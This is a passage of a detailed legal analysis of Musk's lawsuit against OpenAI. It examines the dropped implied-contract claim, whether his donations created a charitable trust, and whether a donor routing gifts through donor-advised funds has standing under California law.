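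In March the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial. She wrote that it was "debatable" whether Musk's emails and social media posts amounted to a contract or a charitable trust, Firstpost reported. She did not accept OpenAI's position that there was "no evidence" of commitments made to win his donations, according to Courthouse News.

Two months later, Musk faced an easier test. A claim needs only to be plausible to survive a motion to dismiss, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025) noted. His express contract claim still failed. Both sides agreed that no single document was the contract, but Musk argued that emails exchanged between 2015 and 2019 together formed one. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed and did not allow him to amend the claim.

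She explained this point in a few sentences and did not go through the emails one by one. The problem was probably that the emails contained plans and reassurances spread over four years, without one clear set of terms that both sides had accepted. The number of messages cannot have been the whole problem, because people can make a contract by email.

She let the implied-in-fact claim continue because Musk had adequately alleged that the defendants' conduct showed an agreement, that he had performed his part, and that their breach had harmed him. She dismissed his claim that OpenAI had violated the duty of good faith implied in every contract, because it repeated the implied-in-fact claim. Musk could have rewritten the good faith claim, but it was not among those still pending in January 2026.

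The surviving contract claim went into discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Musk could now look for evidence of how OpenAI's leaders had understood his gifts. It was still hard to prove a contract from the parties' conduct. For several years he gave money while OpenAI operated as a nonprofit and published much of its work, which was consistent with a contract but also with ordinary donations to a research charity. He needed evidence of conduct that made sense only if OpenAI thought it owed him something in return.

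### The choice of October 2025

Musk never had to prove the implied contract, because the judge made him choose between it and unjust enrichment. Her order of 1 May 2025 confusingly told him to elect "either a quasi-contract or unjust enrichment claim, but not both", although elsewhere it treated those as two names for the same thing. A later order made him choose again, and on 9 October 2025 he chose to pursue unjust enrichment rather than breach of an implied-in-fact contract, according to the ruling on FindLaw.

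Breach of contract and unjust enrichment conflict as theories, because a breach claim requires a contract and unjust enrichment applies when no contract settles the matter. A claimant may plead both in case one fails, but cannot recover the same money under both. Musk probably chose unjust enrichment because he would not have to prove the precise terms of a deal he had never put in writing.

In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers still described the unjust enrichment claim as resting on allegations that Musk and the OpenAI defendants had "an implied agreement" and that the defendants had not kept to it. In the charitable trust claim, Musk also argued that the same two promises, nonprofit status and open source, were conditions attached to his gifts.

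His choice also hurt his claim that Microsoft had interfered with his contract. To win that claim, he had to prove that a valid contract existed, that Microsoft knew about it and acted to bring about a breach, and that the breach happened and harmed him. In May 2025 the judge had let the interference claim proceed against Microsoft because she was also letting the implied contract claim proceed. She dismissed the interference claim against OpenAI's for-profit companies because Musk had described them as extensions of OpenAI itself, and under California law an agent cannot interfere with its own principal's contract.

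Once Musk dropped the contract claim, he had no basis for the interference claim. Microsoft made this point in a footnote to its summary judgment motion, and Musk's lawyers conceded it. Musk had chosen a theory designed for cases without a contract, so he could hardly tell the same jury that Microsoft had disrupted a valid one, although in theory a person can decline to sue over a breach and still maintain that there was a contract. Gonzalez Rogers ruled for Microsoft because of the concession, without deciding whether it had interfered with anything. The aiding and abetting claim did not need a contract, because the duty behind it could come from a charitable trust.

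## Whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust

After Musk dropped his contract claim, his case against OpenAI rested mainly on charitable trust law. He argued that he had donated for a particular purpose and that OpenAI had a legal duty to keep to it. No court decided whether he was right. Gonzalez Rogers considered the evidence twice before trial and found it open to dispute both times. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, which was about timing.

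### What makes a charitable trust

In a trust, one person, the trustee, owns property but must use it for someone else's benefit. The person who hands over the property is the settlor. A private trust might benefit the settlor's grandchildren, while a charitable trust benefits the public.

In her January 2026 order, available on FindLaw, the judge took the three elements of a charitable trust from a 1999 California case, *City of Palm Springs v. Living Desert Reserve*. The donor must show an intention to create a trust, the trust must have property, and its purpose must be charitable. The donor does not have to use the word "trust" but must make the intention clear to others.

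A trust, unlike a contract, does not require an exchange, so Musk did not have to prove that OpenAI had promised him anything in return for his money. But he did have to prove that he meant to restrict the money to a purpose, and shared enthusiasm for a plan would not prove that. With an ordinary gift, the charity's directors decide how to use the money within the charity's purposes.

A gift can also be conditional, meaning that the charity forfeits it if it breaks the condition. The order of 4 March 2025 from the US District Court for the Northern District of California cites a 2005 case, *L.B. Research v. UCLA Foundation*, for the rule that California courts prefer to treat a gift as a trust rather than a conditional gift, unless the gift document expressly provides for forfeiture. Musk had no such document, and OpenAI pointed out in its October 2025 motion that he had disclaimed any right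 to get his donations back. The rule was of limited help to him because it applies only to restricted gifts, and OpenAI argued that his gifts had no restrictions.

### General and specific purposes

Both sides relied on the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, the American Law Institute's summary of trust law, which courts often follow but are not required to. Section 28 lists the purposes that count as charitable, including the advancement of knowledge and anything else that benefits the community. Research into AI for the public's benefit easily qualifies, and OpenAI did not dispute that Musk's donations were charitable.

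The dispute was about a comment on that section. Under that comment, a donation to a charitable institution for its general purposes is charitable but does not create a trust "as that term is ...", whereas a donation for a specific purpose, "such as to support medical research", does.

A charity that receives a general gift still has to use it for charity. OpenAI cited a 1953 California Supreme Court decision, *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County*, under which everything a purely charitable corporation owns is subject to a kind of charitable trust for the purposes in its articles of incorporation. OpenAI argued that its mission applied equally to every donation and so could not distinguish Musk's gifts from the others. But the same decision meant that OpenAI could not treat his money as private property, whatever the jury decided about his two terms.

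The distinction between a general gift and a specific trust still mattered because a charity can sometimes change its general purposes. In April 2020, OpenAI amended its certificate of incorporation, replacing the commitment to "seek to open source technology" with one to "seek to distribute it". The amendment could change what OpenAI had to do if open source was only one of its general purposes, but not if it was a term of a trust over Musk's money. Even a general purpose is hard to change. Michael Dorff, who heads a business law institute at UCLA, said that a nonprofit is supposed to change its purpose only when the original one is defunct (Meyer, 2025, *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*). A specific trust could also help Musk show that he had the right to sue, which a general gift might not.

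### Musk's two terms

Musk argued that he gave OpenAI money for a charitable purpose and on two terms, that it would remain a nonprofit and that it would be open source. He also argued that OpenAI's leaders knew about the terms when they took the money. If all of this was true, OpenAI held the money in trust and had to respect both terms.

OpenAI's only objection to the first step was that the money had passed through other charities, and it did not contest the second. The case depended on the third and fourth steps, for which Musk's most direct evidence was his own testimony. He described the two terms in his deposition. *Musk Testifies Altman 'Looting' OpenAI Charity For Own Gain* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on his first day at trial he testified that he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

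Musk's side did not always describe the terms in the same way. Fortune (2025) reported that after the March 2025 ruling, his lawyer Marc Toberoff said he looked forward to a jury confirming that Altman had known the contributions "had to be used for the public's benefit rather than his own enrichment". That requirement applies to a gift to any charity and includes neither of the two terms. By the end of the trial, Local News Matters described the purpose as the safe development of AI on an open-source basis, for humanity and not for anyone's financial enrichment. This version adds safety and replaces the nonprofit term with a broader ban on private gain. The differences may only reflect paraphrasing by lawyers and reporters, but there would have been no room for them if Musk had written his terms down.

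### The injunction ruling of March 2025

The judge first weighed this evidence when Musk asked for a preliminary injunction. He had to show that he was likely to win, that he would otherwise suffer harm no later judgment could repair, that the balance of hardship favoured him and that an injunction would serve the public interest.

She listed seven emails or exchanges that Musk had submitted, dating from June 2015 to September 2017, along with some of his posts on X from 2023 and 2024. She found that "no contract or gifting document with terms and conditions exists" apart from these.

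Few of the emails are about terms for a gift. In December 2015 Musk congratulated the founders on "a great beginning". In February 2016 he told Altman to do whatever it took to hire talented people, because he feared that Google's AI company DeepMind would win. In March 2016 he replied "Sounds good" when Brockman described OpenAI's altruistic aims. An email from April 2016 helps Musk's case more. He wrote that AI's power should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why they had created OpenAI. He was making quarterly gifts at the time, so the email is good evidence of what he hoped his money would achieve, but weaker evidence that he was restricting how OpenAI could use it.

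The September 2017 exchange about a "firm commitment" comes closest to stating a term. But a donor cannot add restrictions to an outright gift after making it, and Musk had made his last quarterly gift in May. At most, the exchange could have attached a term to the money he gave afterward, which was mainly rent. His deposition lends that narrower claim some support, because he testified that he agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he understood that its mission as "a nonprofit open-source company continued".

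Gonzalez Rogers weighed the emails against evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself, and called his chance of success "a toss-up". She did not divide the gifts by date.

She was more favourable to Musk on the other requirements. If a trust existed, she wrote, preventing a breach would be in the public interest and the balance of hardship would "certainly tip" toward him. She saw no unfairness in briefly preserving OpenAI's structure, since Altman and Brockman had said they had no intention of using OpenAI to enrich themselves.

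The judge's reasoning about harm concerned taxpayers more than Musk. At the February hearing she had called it a "stretch" to say he would suffer irreparable harm, and described the case as "billionaires vs. billionaires", Fortune reported. In the order she focused on the tax deductions donors receive because their money is going to charity. She agreed that there is serious and irreparable harm when a nonprofit uses publicly subsidised money to turn itself into a for-profit. She also thought Musk's offer of about $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets, made in February 2025, undermined his claim of irreparable harm, but she did not need to rely on the offer.

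Because of this possible harm to the public, she offered an early trial in the order refusing the injunction. She proposed to try this claim, and perhaps the related contract claims, in the autumn of 2025 and put everything else on hold. She made no such offer on Musk's three other requests for an injunction, which concerned antitrust law and self-dealing. She rejected those for lack of evidence or because the plaintiffs had no right to bring them.

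Some lawyers saw the ruling as good news for Musk. Stanford's Joseph Grundfest read it to mean "that there might well be a charitable trust", according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). That is a fair reading of "toss-up", but it is equally fair to conclude that there might well be no trust. Dorff called the ruling "a big win" because a pending trial would make it harder for OpenAI to go ahead.

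Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, was more sceptical. She told Meyer that a donor without a binding contract cannot control whether a nonprofit converts. This goes too far as a statement of trust law, since a trust does not need a contract. But Musk had no written gift agreement with the charity, which is how donors normally prove their intent, as Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* notes. He relied instead on an alleged agreement among the charity's founders, an arrangement that the group, which advocates for donors, considers rare.

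### OpenAI's objections

In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI mainly objected that the supposed terms only repeated its public mission. It compared the commitments in Musk's complaint with its certificate of incorporation and charter and found that they matched. Musk's lawyers had written that his claim rested on "specific public objectives" in OpenAI's founding documents. Everyone who donates to a charity can expect it to follow its mission. If that were enough to create a trust, OpenAI argued, the *Restatement*'s rule about general gifts would mean nothing.

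If the terms of Musk's gifts were the same as the certificate's, he could easily prove that OpenAI knew about them, but it would be hard to show that they were specific to his gifts. Stricter terms, such as a requirement that OpenAI open source everything it safely could, would look more like a specific purpose, but he would need evidence other than the certificate to prove them.

OpenAI also relied on its tax returns and audited accounts, in which it had reported receiving no restricted donations. It said Musk had access to these filings and never objected. The filings are limited evidence because, under the tax instructions OpenAI cited, a restriction counts only if it is more specific than the purposes in a charity's articles. A condition that OpenAI follow its certificate would therefore not have appeared in the returns, even if a donor had insisted on it. The returns do count against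 a stricter condition, since OpenAI should have reported any it knew of. But they reflect OpenAI's classification of the gifts, which Musk may never have thought about.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had no power to put binding restrictions on the money that donor-advised funds and YC.org passed on, and that there was no evidence that they had imposed any themselves. The judge considered the money's indirect route when she decided whether Musk could sue, but not when she discussed the purpose of the trust.

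OpenAI argued more convincingly that Musk's time, expertise and reputation could not be trust property. The California Supreme Court's 1951 decision in *Gonsalves v. Hodgson* supports this position, but the argument did little to weaken his main claim, which was about money.

### The judge's answer in January 2026

Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's main objection, that a donor whose gift already matches the charity's mission must add further conditions to create a trust. She found no case law to support it. In the *Restatement*'s example, a gift to a research hospital for medical research creates a trust even though such research is part of the hospital's ordinary work. She thought the same was true of a gift made on the condition that OpenAI, already a nonprofit and open source, "remain that way".

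She also pointed out that the *Restatement* allows charitable purposes to be broad. That seems less relevant, because OpenAI was arguing that Musk's gifts had no purpose of their own, not denying that his purpose was charitable.

Musk's lawyers had suggested that the rule about general gifts applies to ordinary donors and not to a charity's founders. A founder does have a better claim than a later donor to say that the mission was his condition for giving. But the judge called the argument "novel, and unsupported" and did not rule on it.

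Her ruling meant only that a term matching the mission could create a trust. The parties disputed whether Musk had attached such terms, so she left that question for trial.

### Testimony about restrictions

OpenAI's lawyers spent much of the trial on this question. They asked every witness to describe specific restrictions on Musk's donations, and none did, according to a TechCrunch summary quoted in a blog post by Reece (2026). The witnesses included three people close to Musk: his chief of staff, Sam Teller; his adviser Shivon Zilis; and Jared Birchall, who runs his family office.

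Birchall was the most important of the three because he had handled the donations and so was the most likely to know about any written terms. OpenAI's lawyer Bradley Wilson asked him about a term sheet summarizing the proposed terms for investors in the for-profit arm. Birchall said he had never talked to Musk about it. When he reviewed it, he thought that "a for-profit asking for donations wasn't realistic", Courthouse News reported.

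Birchall's reaction to the term sheet can be read in more than one way. If he had believed that Musk's money depended on OpenAI remaining a nonprofit, a plan to bring in investors would have been an obvious reason to raise the matter with Musk. But the nonprofit was going to control the new company, so Birchall may have seen no conflict. He also seems to have read the document as a request for more money and judged it on that basis.

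The testimony of Musk's own staff is strong evidence that his gifts carried no formal restrictions. It is weaker evidence against an understanding between Musk and Altman, because the people who made the payments may not have known about one. Birchall knew that Musk had held back a payment in 2017, but withholding a later gift does not restrict money already given.

Musk identified no specific terms for his gifts when Savitt asked about the lack of a contract. He replied, "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," and asked what more anyone needed to know, according to Bloomberg. Many donors would probably say the same, but his answer was close to OpenAI's own argument because it suggests that he relied on OpenAI's legal form and saw no need for terms of his own.

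In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that even the people who worked for Musk could not back his claims and that no documents supported his story, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. She said his case depended on strings that gave him "perpetual rights over OpenAI". Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that she also said no testimony or other evidence showed restrictions on his gifts or a commitment by OpenAI's leaders to keep it a nonprofit. This last claim was an exaggeration, because Musk had testified to a condition and Brockman had assured him as late as January 2018 that OpenAI would "try [its] best to remain a non-profit". The jurors could still reasonably have found this evidence too weak.

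Microsoft's defence counsel similarly told The American Lawyer (2026) that nobody had informed Microsoft of any conditions and that its extensive checks before investing had found none. Like OpenAI's own assurances to Microsoft, this is better evidence against a written condition than against a spoken one.

### The hospital example applied to OpenAI

Gonzalez Rogers narrowed her hospital example when she instructed the jury. In January, she had written that a gift to support medical research was enough. In the instructions, as Local News Matters reported them, a specific gift was one to support "medical research on a particular disease", and "a gift to the hospital generally" did not create a trust. Neither example covered a gift for medical research as a whole.

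The change was unhelpful to Musk. A donor who gives a hospital money for research prevents it from spending that money on its other work, such as building a new ward. In 2016 OpenAI did little except AI research, so a gift "for AI research" would have placed almost no limit on how it spent the money, much like a gift to the hospital generally. At trial the defence argued that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

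The open-source term better supported Musk's claim that his gifts were restricted. OpenAI's certificate allowed it to keep some technology closed. If Musk gave money only for research that OpenAI would publish, he was funding only part of its permitted work, like a donor who pays for research on one disease. If he had said so in a letter with his first $5 million, OpenAI would have found it hard to argue that the gift was for its general purposes.

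The nonprofit term is harder to fit into the example because it concerns what kind of organisation OpenAI is, not what it spends money on. The nearest equivalent would be a gift to a local hospital on the condition that it never becomes a for-profit business. A donor could set that condition, but if the hospital spends the money on nurses' wages and becomes a business ten years later, it is difficult to say what trust property it has misused. OpenAI could make the same argument, since the defence argued that it had spent Musk's donations years before he sued. A trust can extend to things that a trustee buys with the money, so Musk could try to trace his gifts into the technology that OpenAI's early researchers developed. He would have had more trouble with the rent, which paid only for the use of an office.

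Under the judge's January reasoning, Musk did not need terms stricter than OpenAI's own mission. But the closer his terms were to that mission, the more reason jurors had to ask how his gifts differed from other donors'. For evidence of stricter terms, jurors would have had to rely on a few emails and Musk's own account of what he had meant.

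## Whether a donor may sue to enforce a charitable trust

To enforce a charitable trust, Musk had to prove that his gifts created one and that he had standing, the right to bring that particular claim to court. American law traditionally gave donors no such right. Gonzalez Rogers ruled in March 2025, and again in January 2026, that Musk had standing. OpenAI disagreed both times, and some of its objections were stronger than they appear in her orders.

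### Why enforcement belongs to the Attorney General

The beneficiaries of a private trust can sue a trustee who misuses the property. A charitable trust benefits the public, and no single member of the public has authority to represent everyone else. The common law therefore made the Attorney General responsible for enforcing charitable trusts. In California the Attorney General still has "primary responsibility" for supervising them, according to a federal ruling reprinted by Tax Notes as *Donor Lacks Standing to Sue Over Management of Donor-Advised Fund* (2021).

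Under the traditional rule, donors cannot enforce a charitable trust unless its terms let them, according to CALI's law school textbook chapter *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*. One reason is that donors no longer own the property once they complete a gift. Another is that a charity may have thousands of donors and could spend a lot of their money defending itself against the unhappy ones.

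An Attorney General has many duties besides enforcing charitable trusts. *A Charitable Catch-22*, an article on who may sue charities in California, argues that the office has too few resources to make enforcing gifts a priority. An Attorney General can let a private person, called a relator, sue in the state's name, but a donor who is refused needs a separate right to sue.

### From Holt to the Restatement (Third)

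California's leading case on the subject is *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (Traynor, 1964), in which the California Supreme Court considered a suit by three of the college's 26 trustees against the other 23. The college had trained osteopaths since 1914 and had raised money for that purpose. The three trustees alleged that the majority was turning it into a conventional medical school. The Attorney General reviewed the plan, concluded that it would not harm the public interest, and declined to sue. He also had not made the three trustees relators.

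The court let the trustees sue anyway. Traynor reasoned that an Attorney General may not learn of wrongdoing at a charity, or may be too busy to act on it. He saw little risk of harassing lawsuits from trustees, who are few and are responsible for running the charity. He also thought the Attorney General had applied the wrong test, because a charity must use its assets for the purposes for which it received them, not just for some other public benefit. That point helps anyone in Musk's position, since OpenAI could not defend a breach of trust just by showing that its new structure did some good.

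But the plaintiffs in *Holt* were trustees, while Musk had left OpenAI's board six years before he filed his federal suit. Two passages in the opinion support different answers on whether donors may sue. In one, Traynor recognised "the interest of donors" who direct their contributions to particular charitable purposes. In the other, he quoted an older decision under which only a person with "some definite interest in the property" may object to its use, meaning a trustee, a beneficiary or someone with a reversionary interest (a right to get the property back). Gonzalez Rogers relied on the first passage and OpenAI on the second. She acknowledged that the first was dicta, a remark the court did not need for its decision. The second is also dicta as to donors, because nobody in the case was suing as one.

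Traynor also adopted section 391 of the *Restatement (Second) of Trusts*, the American Law Institute's 1959 summary of trust law. Under that section, the Attorney General, a co-trustee or a person with a "special interest" in the trust could sue to enforce it. A special interest is a stake beyond that of the general public. The section expressly excluded "the settlor or his heirs", and Musk's main argument was that he was the settlor.

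The next important case, *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (Vogel, 2005), was more favorable to donors. It concerned a $1 million gift for an endowed chair in heart and chest surgery, a professorship paid for from a permanent fund. The donor, a small foundation, required the holder to be a tenured full professor and a trained heart surgeon with an established research record. Eric Behrens, a lawyer for the university, told the Los Angeles Business Journal that a colleague had worried about how detailed the requirements were. The university accepted the gift because it believed it already had a suitable candidate.

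The foundation sued in October 2003. It alleged that UCLA had given the chair to someone unqualified and had then refused to transfer the fund to the University of California, San Francisco, although their agreement required it. UCLA replied that the gift was a charitable trust, which only the Attorney General could enforce. The trial judge agreed, but the appeal court reversed the decision.

Vogel reasoned mainly that the gift was a contract with a condition attached, not a trust, so the donor could enforce it like any other party to a contract. Vogel added that the donor could have sued even if the gift had been a trust, because the Attorney General's power does not "in this type of case" prevent a donor from suing. The opinion does not define the type of case. *A Charitable Catch-22* described the decision as apparently the beginning of a change in California law.

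In 2012 the American Law Institute changed its rule. Section 94 of the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts* lists the settlor among those who may sue, and under the official comments a settlor has a special interest simply by being the settlor. The comments justify this by donors' reasonable expectations and the need for better enforcement. They also call it "a departure" from traditional doctrine, a phrase OpenAI quoted in its motion for summary judgment.

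### Two readings of California law

Gonzalez Rogers first accepted Musk's standing in a footnote to her March 2025 order, citing "the modern trend". Her January 2026 order, available on FindLaw, gave fuller reasons. She reasoned that *Holt* had made the *Restatement (Second)* part of California law, that the *Restatement (Third)* had since updated it, and that California courts regularly consult the newer version. OpenAI had cited no case requiring courts to adopt the new edition one provision at a time. She also relied on a California Probate Code section under which trust law continues to develop as judges adapt it to new conditions.

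OpenAI answered that a federal court applying state law must take that law as it stands and may not predict how it will change. It argued that no California court had endorsed the *Restatement (Third)*'s rule on settlors.

Both sides discussed a 2022 California Court of Appeal decision about Narcotics Anonymous, which that organisation posted as *Ruling on Appeal Aug2022* (2022). A regional group had sued to enforce a trust and lost. The court described section 94 as an update of the rule that *Holt* had relied on, which supports Gonzalez Rogers. But the group was not the settlor, and its claim to a special interest failed because the settlor could still revoke the trust. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the settlor of an irrevocable charitable trust can sue, and OpenAI was right that it did not.

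The judge's other citations have a similar weakness. They show that California courts look to the newer *Restatement* for guidance, but she cited no case in which one had let a settlor sue because of section 94. Following an update that reverses the old rule is harder to justify than following one that clarifies it, because the American Law Institute is a private body and cannot overrule the California Supreme Court. In her favour, the plaintiffs in *Holt* were not suing as settlors, so that court did not have to apply the exclusion of settlors, and its opinion includes a sympathetic remark about donors. A California appeal court might well agree with her, but that would be a new step.

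She also found, in the alternative, that Musk had a special interest even apart from the new rule on settlors. Her first ground was that he was the settlor, but this adds little because she took it from a comment to the same section of the *Restatement (Third)*. Her second was that Musk had "retained the right to advise the charitable trust". The comments do recognise a special interest where a trust reserves to the settlor a power to advise the trustee. But the documents she cited were from his donor-advised funds, and they gave him a right to advise those funds about donations, not a right to advise OpenAI. Her last ground was that he had some evidence that he had attached conditions to his gifts, which was one of the questions she was leaving for trial.

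### Whether a donor must be able to get the gift back

OpenAI argued that a donor cannot sue without a reversionary interest, which Musk had disclaimed. Its clearest authority was *Horiike v. Humane Society*, a 2016 decision in which a federal trial court in Los Angeles treated it as "well established" that a settlor without a reversionary interest cannot sue, and held that *L.B. Research* had not changed this. The same court reached the same conclusion in *Jimirro v. Paley Center for Media* in April 2025. Neither decision bound Gonzalez Rogers, and she did not discuss them.

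The "well established" language came from Yegan (2007), in *Patton v. Sherwood*, a California appeal that the settlor won. He had set up three irrevocable trusts that would pay an income for a time and then leave the rest to charity. After he had the trustee removed, the trial judge would not let him object to the trustee's accounts. Yegan held that he could enforce the trusts because their terms allowed it. The case is therefore better authority for an exception to the rule than for the rule, but it doesn't help Musk much, since he had no trust document to rely on.

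*L.B. Research* was the precedent with the most similar facts, and the judge thought Musk's position was like that of the donor foundation in that case. The two sets of gifts compare as follows.

| | The L.B. gift | Musk's gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1 million for one endowed chair | About $38 million over four years |
| Route | Directly to the UCLA Foundation | Through donor-advised funds and YC.org |
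| Terms | An agreement signed by both sides | No gift document; Musk relied on emails, OpenAI's founding documents and his own testimony |
| Purpose | A heart surgeon who met listed criteria and did basic research | According to Musk, a lab that stayed nonprofit and open source |
| Reports to the donor | Yearly accounts and a summary of the work, forever | None required in writing |
| If the charity broke the terms | The fund would go to another University of California medical school | No provision |
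| What happened to the money | It stayed in a permanent fund | OpenAI said it had spent it years before the suit |

OpenAI had claimed that the L.B. agreement "provided for a reversion". In a footnote, Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that the money would have gone to a different medical school, not back to the foundation. This undermines OpenAI's argument, because the court in *L.B. Research* let a donor sue even though it had no right to get its money back.

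But she then wrote that Musk had "a similar advisement interest", and the similarity is hard to see. The L.B. foundation had specified in writing where the money would go if UCLA failed. Its wishes would have become advisory only if every medical school in the University of California gave up that kind of surgery. Musk could advise his funds about where to send money, but no document gave him a say once OpenAI had received it.

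The order also describes *L.B. Research* as a case about enforcing a trust, without mentioning that the court in that case mainly held that there was a contract. Musk had abandoned his contract claim three months earlier, so he could rely only on that court's alternative reason, which was limited to "this type of case". If that phrase means a gift with a stated restriction, Musk may have qualified, depending on how the jury viewed his evidence. He did not qualify if it means a gift under a signed agreement that names another recipient in case of breach.

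### Money that Musk no longer owned

OpenAI's other main objection was that Musk had given the money indirectly, through YC.org, the fiscal sponsor, and then through donor-advised funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity.

According to *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (Smith and Bress, 2022), donors use donor-advised funds because they can take the whole tax deduction in the year they pay the money in, which is useful when their income is unusually high, and the sponsoring charity can pass the money on later. Tax law allows the deduction only if the gift is complete, so the sponsor does not have to follow the donor's advice and must confirm in writing that it has "exclusive legal control" over the money.

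Fiscal sponsorship involves a similar bargain. Donors get a tax deduction that a project without its own tax exemption cannot offer, but under a 1968 Internal Revenue Service ruling that OpenAI cited, the sponsor must keep control of the funds and discretion over their use.

Nobody identified a case in which YC.org or a donor-advised fund failed to pass money to OpenAI when Musk advised it to. OpenAI had told him to give through YC.org, which had assured him beforehand that it could send the money on. It is therefore a little awkward for OpenAI to argue that he lost his rights by following its instructions, although this point does not apply to the donor-advised funds he used later.

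OpenAI relied mainly on *Pinkert*, a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Gonzalez Rogers. Philip Pinkert had opened a donor-advised account at Schwab Charitable in 2007. He sued for himself and other account holders, alleging that excessive fees and poor investment choices had left less money for charity. The court dismissed his case for lack of standing under Article III, the part of the US Constitution that limits federal courts to real disputes. To have standing, a claimant must show that he has suffered a concrete injury, that the defendant probably caused it and that a court could probably remedy it.

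Pinkert argued that he had kept a right to direct the money. Smith and Bress both concluded that he had only a right to give advice, and he did not allege that Schwab Charitable had refused to listen to it. He also claimed harm to his reputation and to his ability to express his values through giving. Smith, writing for the majority, found that Pinkert had not alleged actual or imminent harm of either kind. Bress would have gone further and held that a donor who has irrevocably given up the money can never sue on that basis.

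Gonzalez Rogers distinguished Pinkert's case on three grounds. One was that Musk was suing the charity that finally received the money for breaking the terms of the donation, whereas Pinkert had sued the fund over its fees. The difference is real, but OpenAI argued that it weakened Musk's position because he was one step further from the defendant. It said no court had ever let a donor to an intermediary sue the next charity for breach of trust.

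She also wrote that Musk's claim was based on a right he had kept and used, the right to advise the funds to give to OpenAI. This reason is less convincing. Pinkert had the same right and lost because nobody had interfered with it, and nobody had interfered with Musk's either. If OpenAI injured him, it did so by ignoring conditions on the gifts, which has nothing to do with his right to advise Vanguard or Fidelity.

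Her final ground came from the trial court's ruling in *Pinkert*. Judge Laurel Beeler had distinguished *L.B. Research* because it involved a restricted gift, while Pinkert's gift was unrestricted. Musk claimed that his gifts were restricted, which would put him closer to the L.B. foundation. This is the best of the three grounds, but it depends on when the restrictions could have attached. OpenAI and the judge in Musk's case agreed that his contributions to the funds were unconditional and irrevocable. Any condition therefore had to attach later, when the funds sent the money to OpenAI, and OpenAI denied that any did.

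OpenAI argued that if anyone had created a trust, it was Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org, since they owned the money when OpenAI received it. Gonzalez Rogers called Musk the settlor because he had created the trust, but she did not explain how he could do that with someone else's property. The funds may have adopted his purpose by acting on his advice, but he would still have needed evidence that they knew what it was.

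Her practical argument was stronger. She wrote that barring every donor who gives through an intermediary from suing would "significantly reduce" enforcement of many charitable trusts. A sponsor that has made a grant on a customer's advice has little reason to spend its own money suing the recipient. But donors choose these funds partly for the tax benefits they get by giving up control, and her ruling may let them keep some of that control.

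Article III standing is required only in federal court, so losing on that issue would not have stopped Musk from returning to state court, where he had started. But OpenAI also argued that he had lost any interest in the money under California law, and that argument would also have applied in state court. Beeler had ruled against Pinkert on California law as well, and the Ninth Circuit did not review that ruling. Gonzalez Rogers treated the intermediaries as an Article III issue and did not separately decide whether they ended a donor's special interest under state law.

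### Section 5142 and a Delaware charity

The parties also argued about section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, which lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust by a nonprofit corporation. The list consists of the corporation, or a member acting in its name; its officers and directors; the Attorney General or a relator; and anyone with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets. It does not include donors as such.

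OpenAI, a Delaware corporation, argued that section 5142 did not apply to it because the code defines the corporations it covers as those organised under California law, with exceptions that do not fit OpenAI. It also relied on the internal affairs doctrine, under which only the state where a company is incorporated regulates how it is run. It added that no court had ever applied the section to a corporation from outside California.

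In a footnote, Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument about internal affairs. She reasoned that California had the closer connection because OpenAI had built up its assets, had its headquarters and had allegedly broken its duties there. That is a reasonable answer to which state's law should govern, but it does not address the code's own definition, which might exclude a Delaware corporation even if California law governs.

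Musk would also have had to fit one of the categories on the list. He had left the board years before he sued. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court let a director continue a case after her term ended, but she had been in office when she sued. Musk had also disclaimed any right to get the money back and dropped his contract claim. The judge found that he qualified through his special interest and an "arguable quasi-contractual interest", neither of which is on the list. Since a quasi-contract does not require a real contract, it is odd to count it as a contractual interest in the charity's assets.

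According to Tax Notes, Schwab Charitable argued in *Pinkert* that the list was complete, so no one could sue under the older common law. Beeler did not adopt that argument and considered the common law separately. *L.B. Research* also weighs against it, since the court there was willing to let a donor enforce a trust, relying on *Holt*. But if a higher court agreed with Schwab Charitable, most of the debate about the *Restatements* would become irrelevant to charitable corporations.

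### What the public enforcers did

The officials with the clearest right to sue OpenAI chose not to. In April 2025, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, declined to join Musk's case. Musk also applied to become a relator, which would have let him sue in the state's name and avoid the question of whether a donor may sue. That application failed, as OpenAI pointed out in its motion.

In October 2025 the Attorneys General of California and Delaware agreed to terms with OpenAI that allowed it to complete its restructuring. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the new company's directors. The public enforcers in both states had therefore accepted the restructuring that Musk wanted the court to undo.

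A good practical argument against letting donors sue is that an Attorney General can weigh the interests of the whole public and negotiate a compromise, which a charity has less reason to accept if a single donor can challenge it afterwards. Musk also ran a competing AI company and had offered to buy OpenAI's assets, which made him a less obvious representative of the public than most donors.

Still, the officials were reviewing a restructuring, so their decisions do not show that OpenAI had kept to the terms Musk claimed he had attached to his gifts. In *Holt*, too, the Attorney General had decided that a charity's new direction was acceptable, but Traynor held that a change could serve the public interest and still breach a trust. If a donor can never sue, there may be nobody left to argue that such a change is a breach.

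### Scholars, and the weight of the ruling

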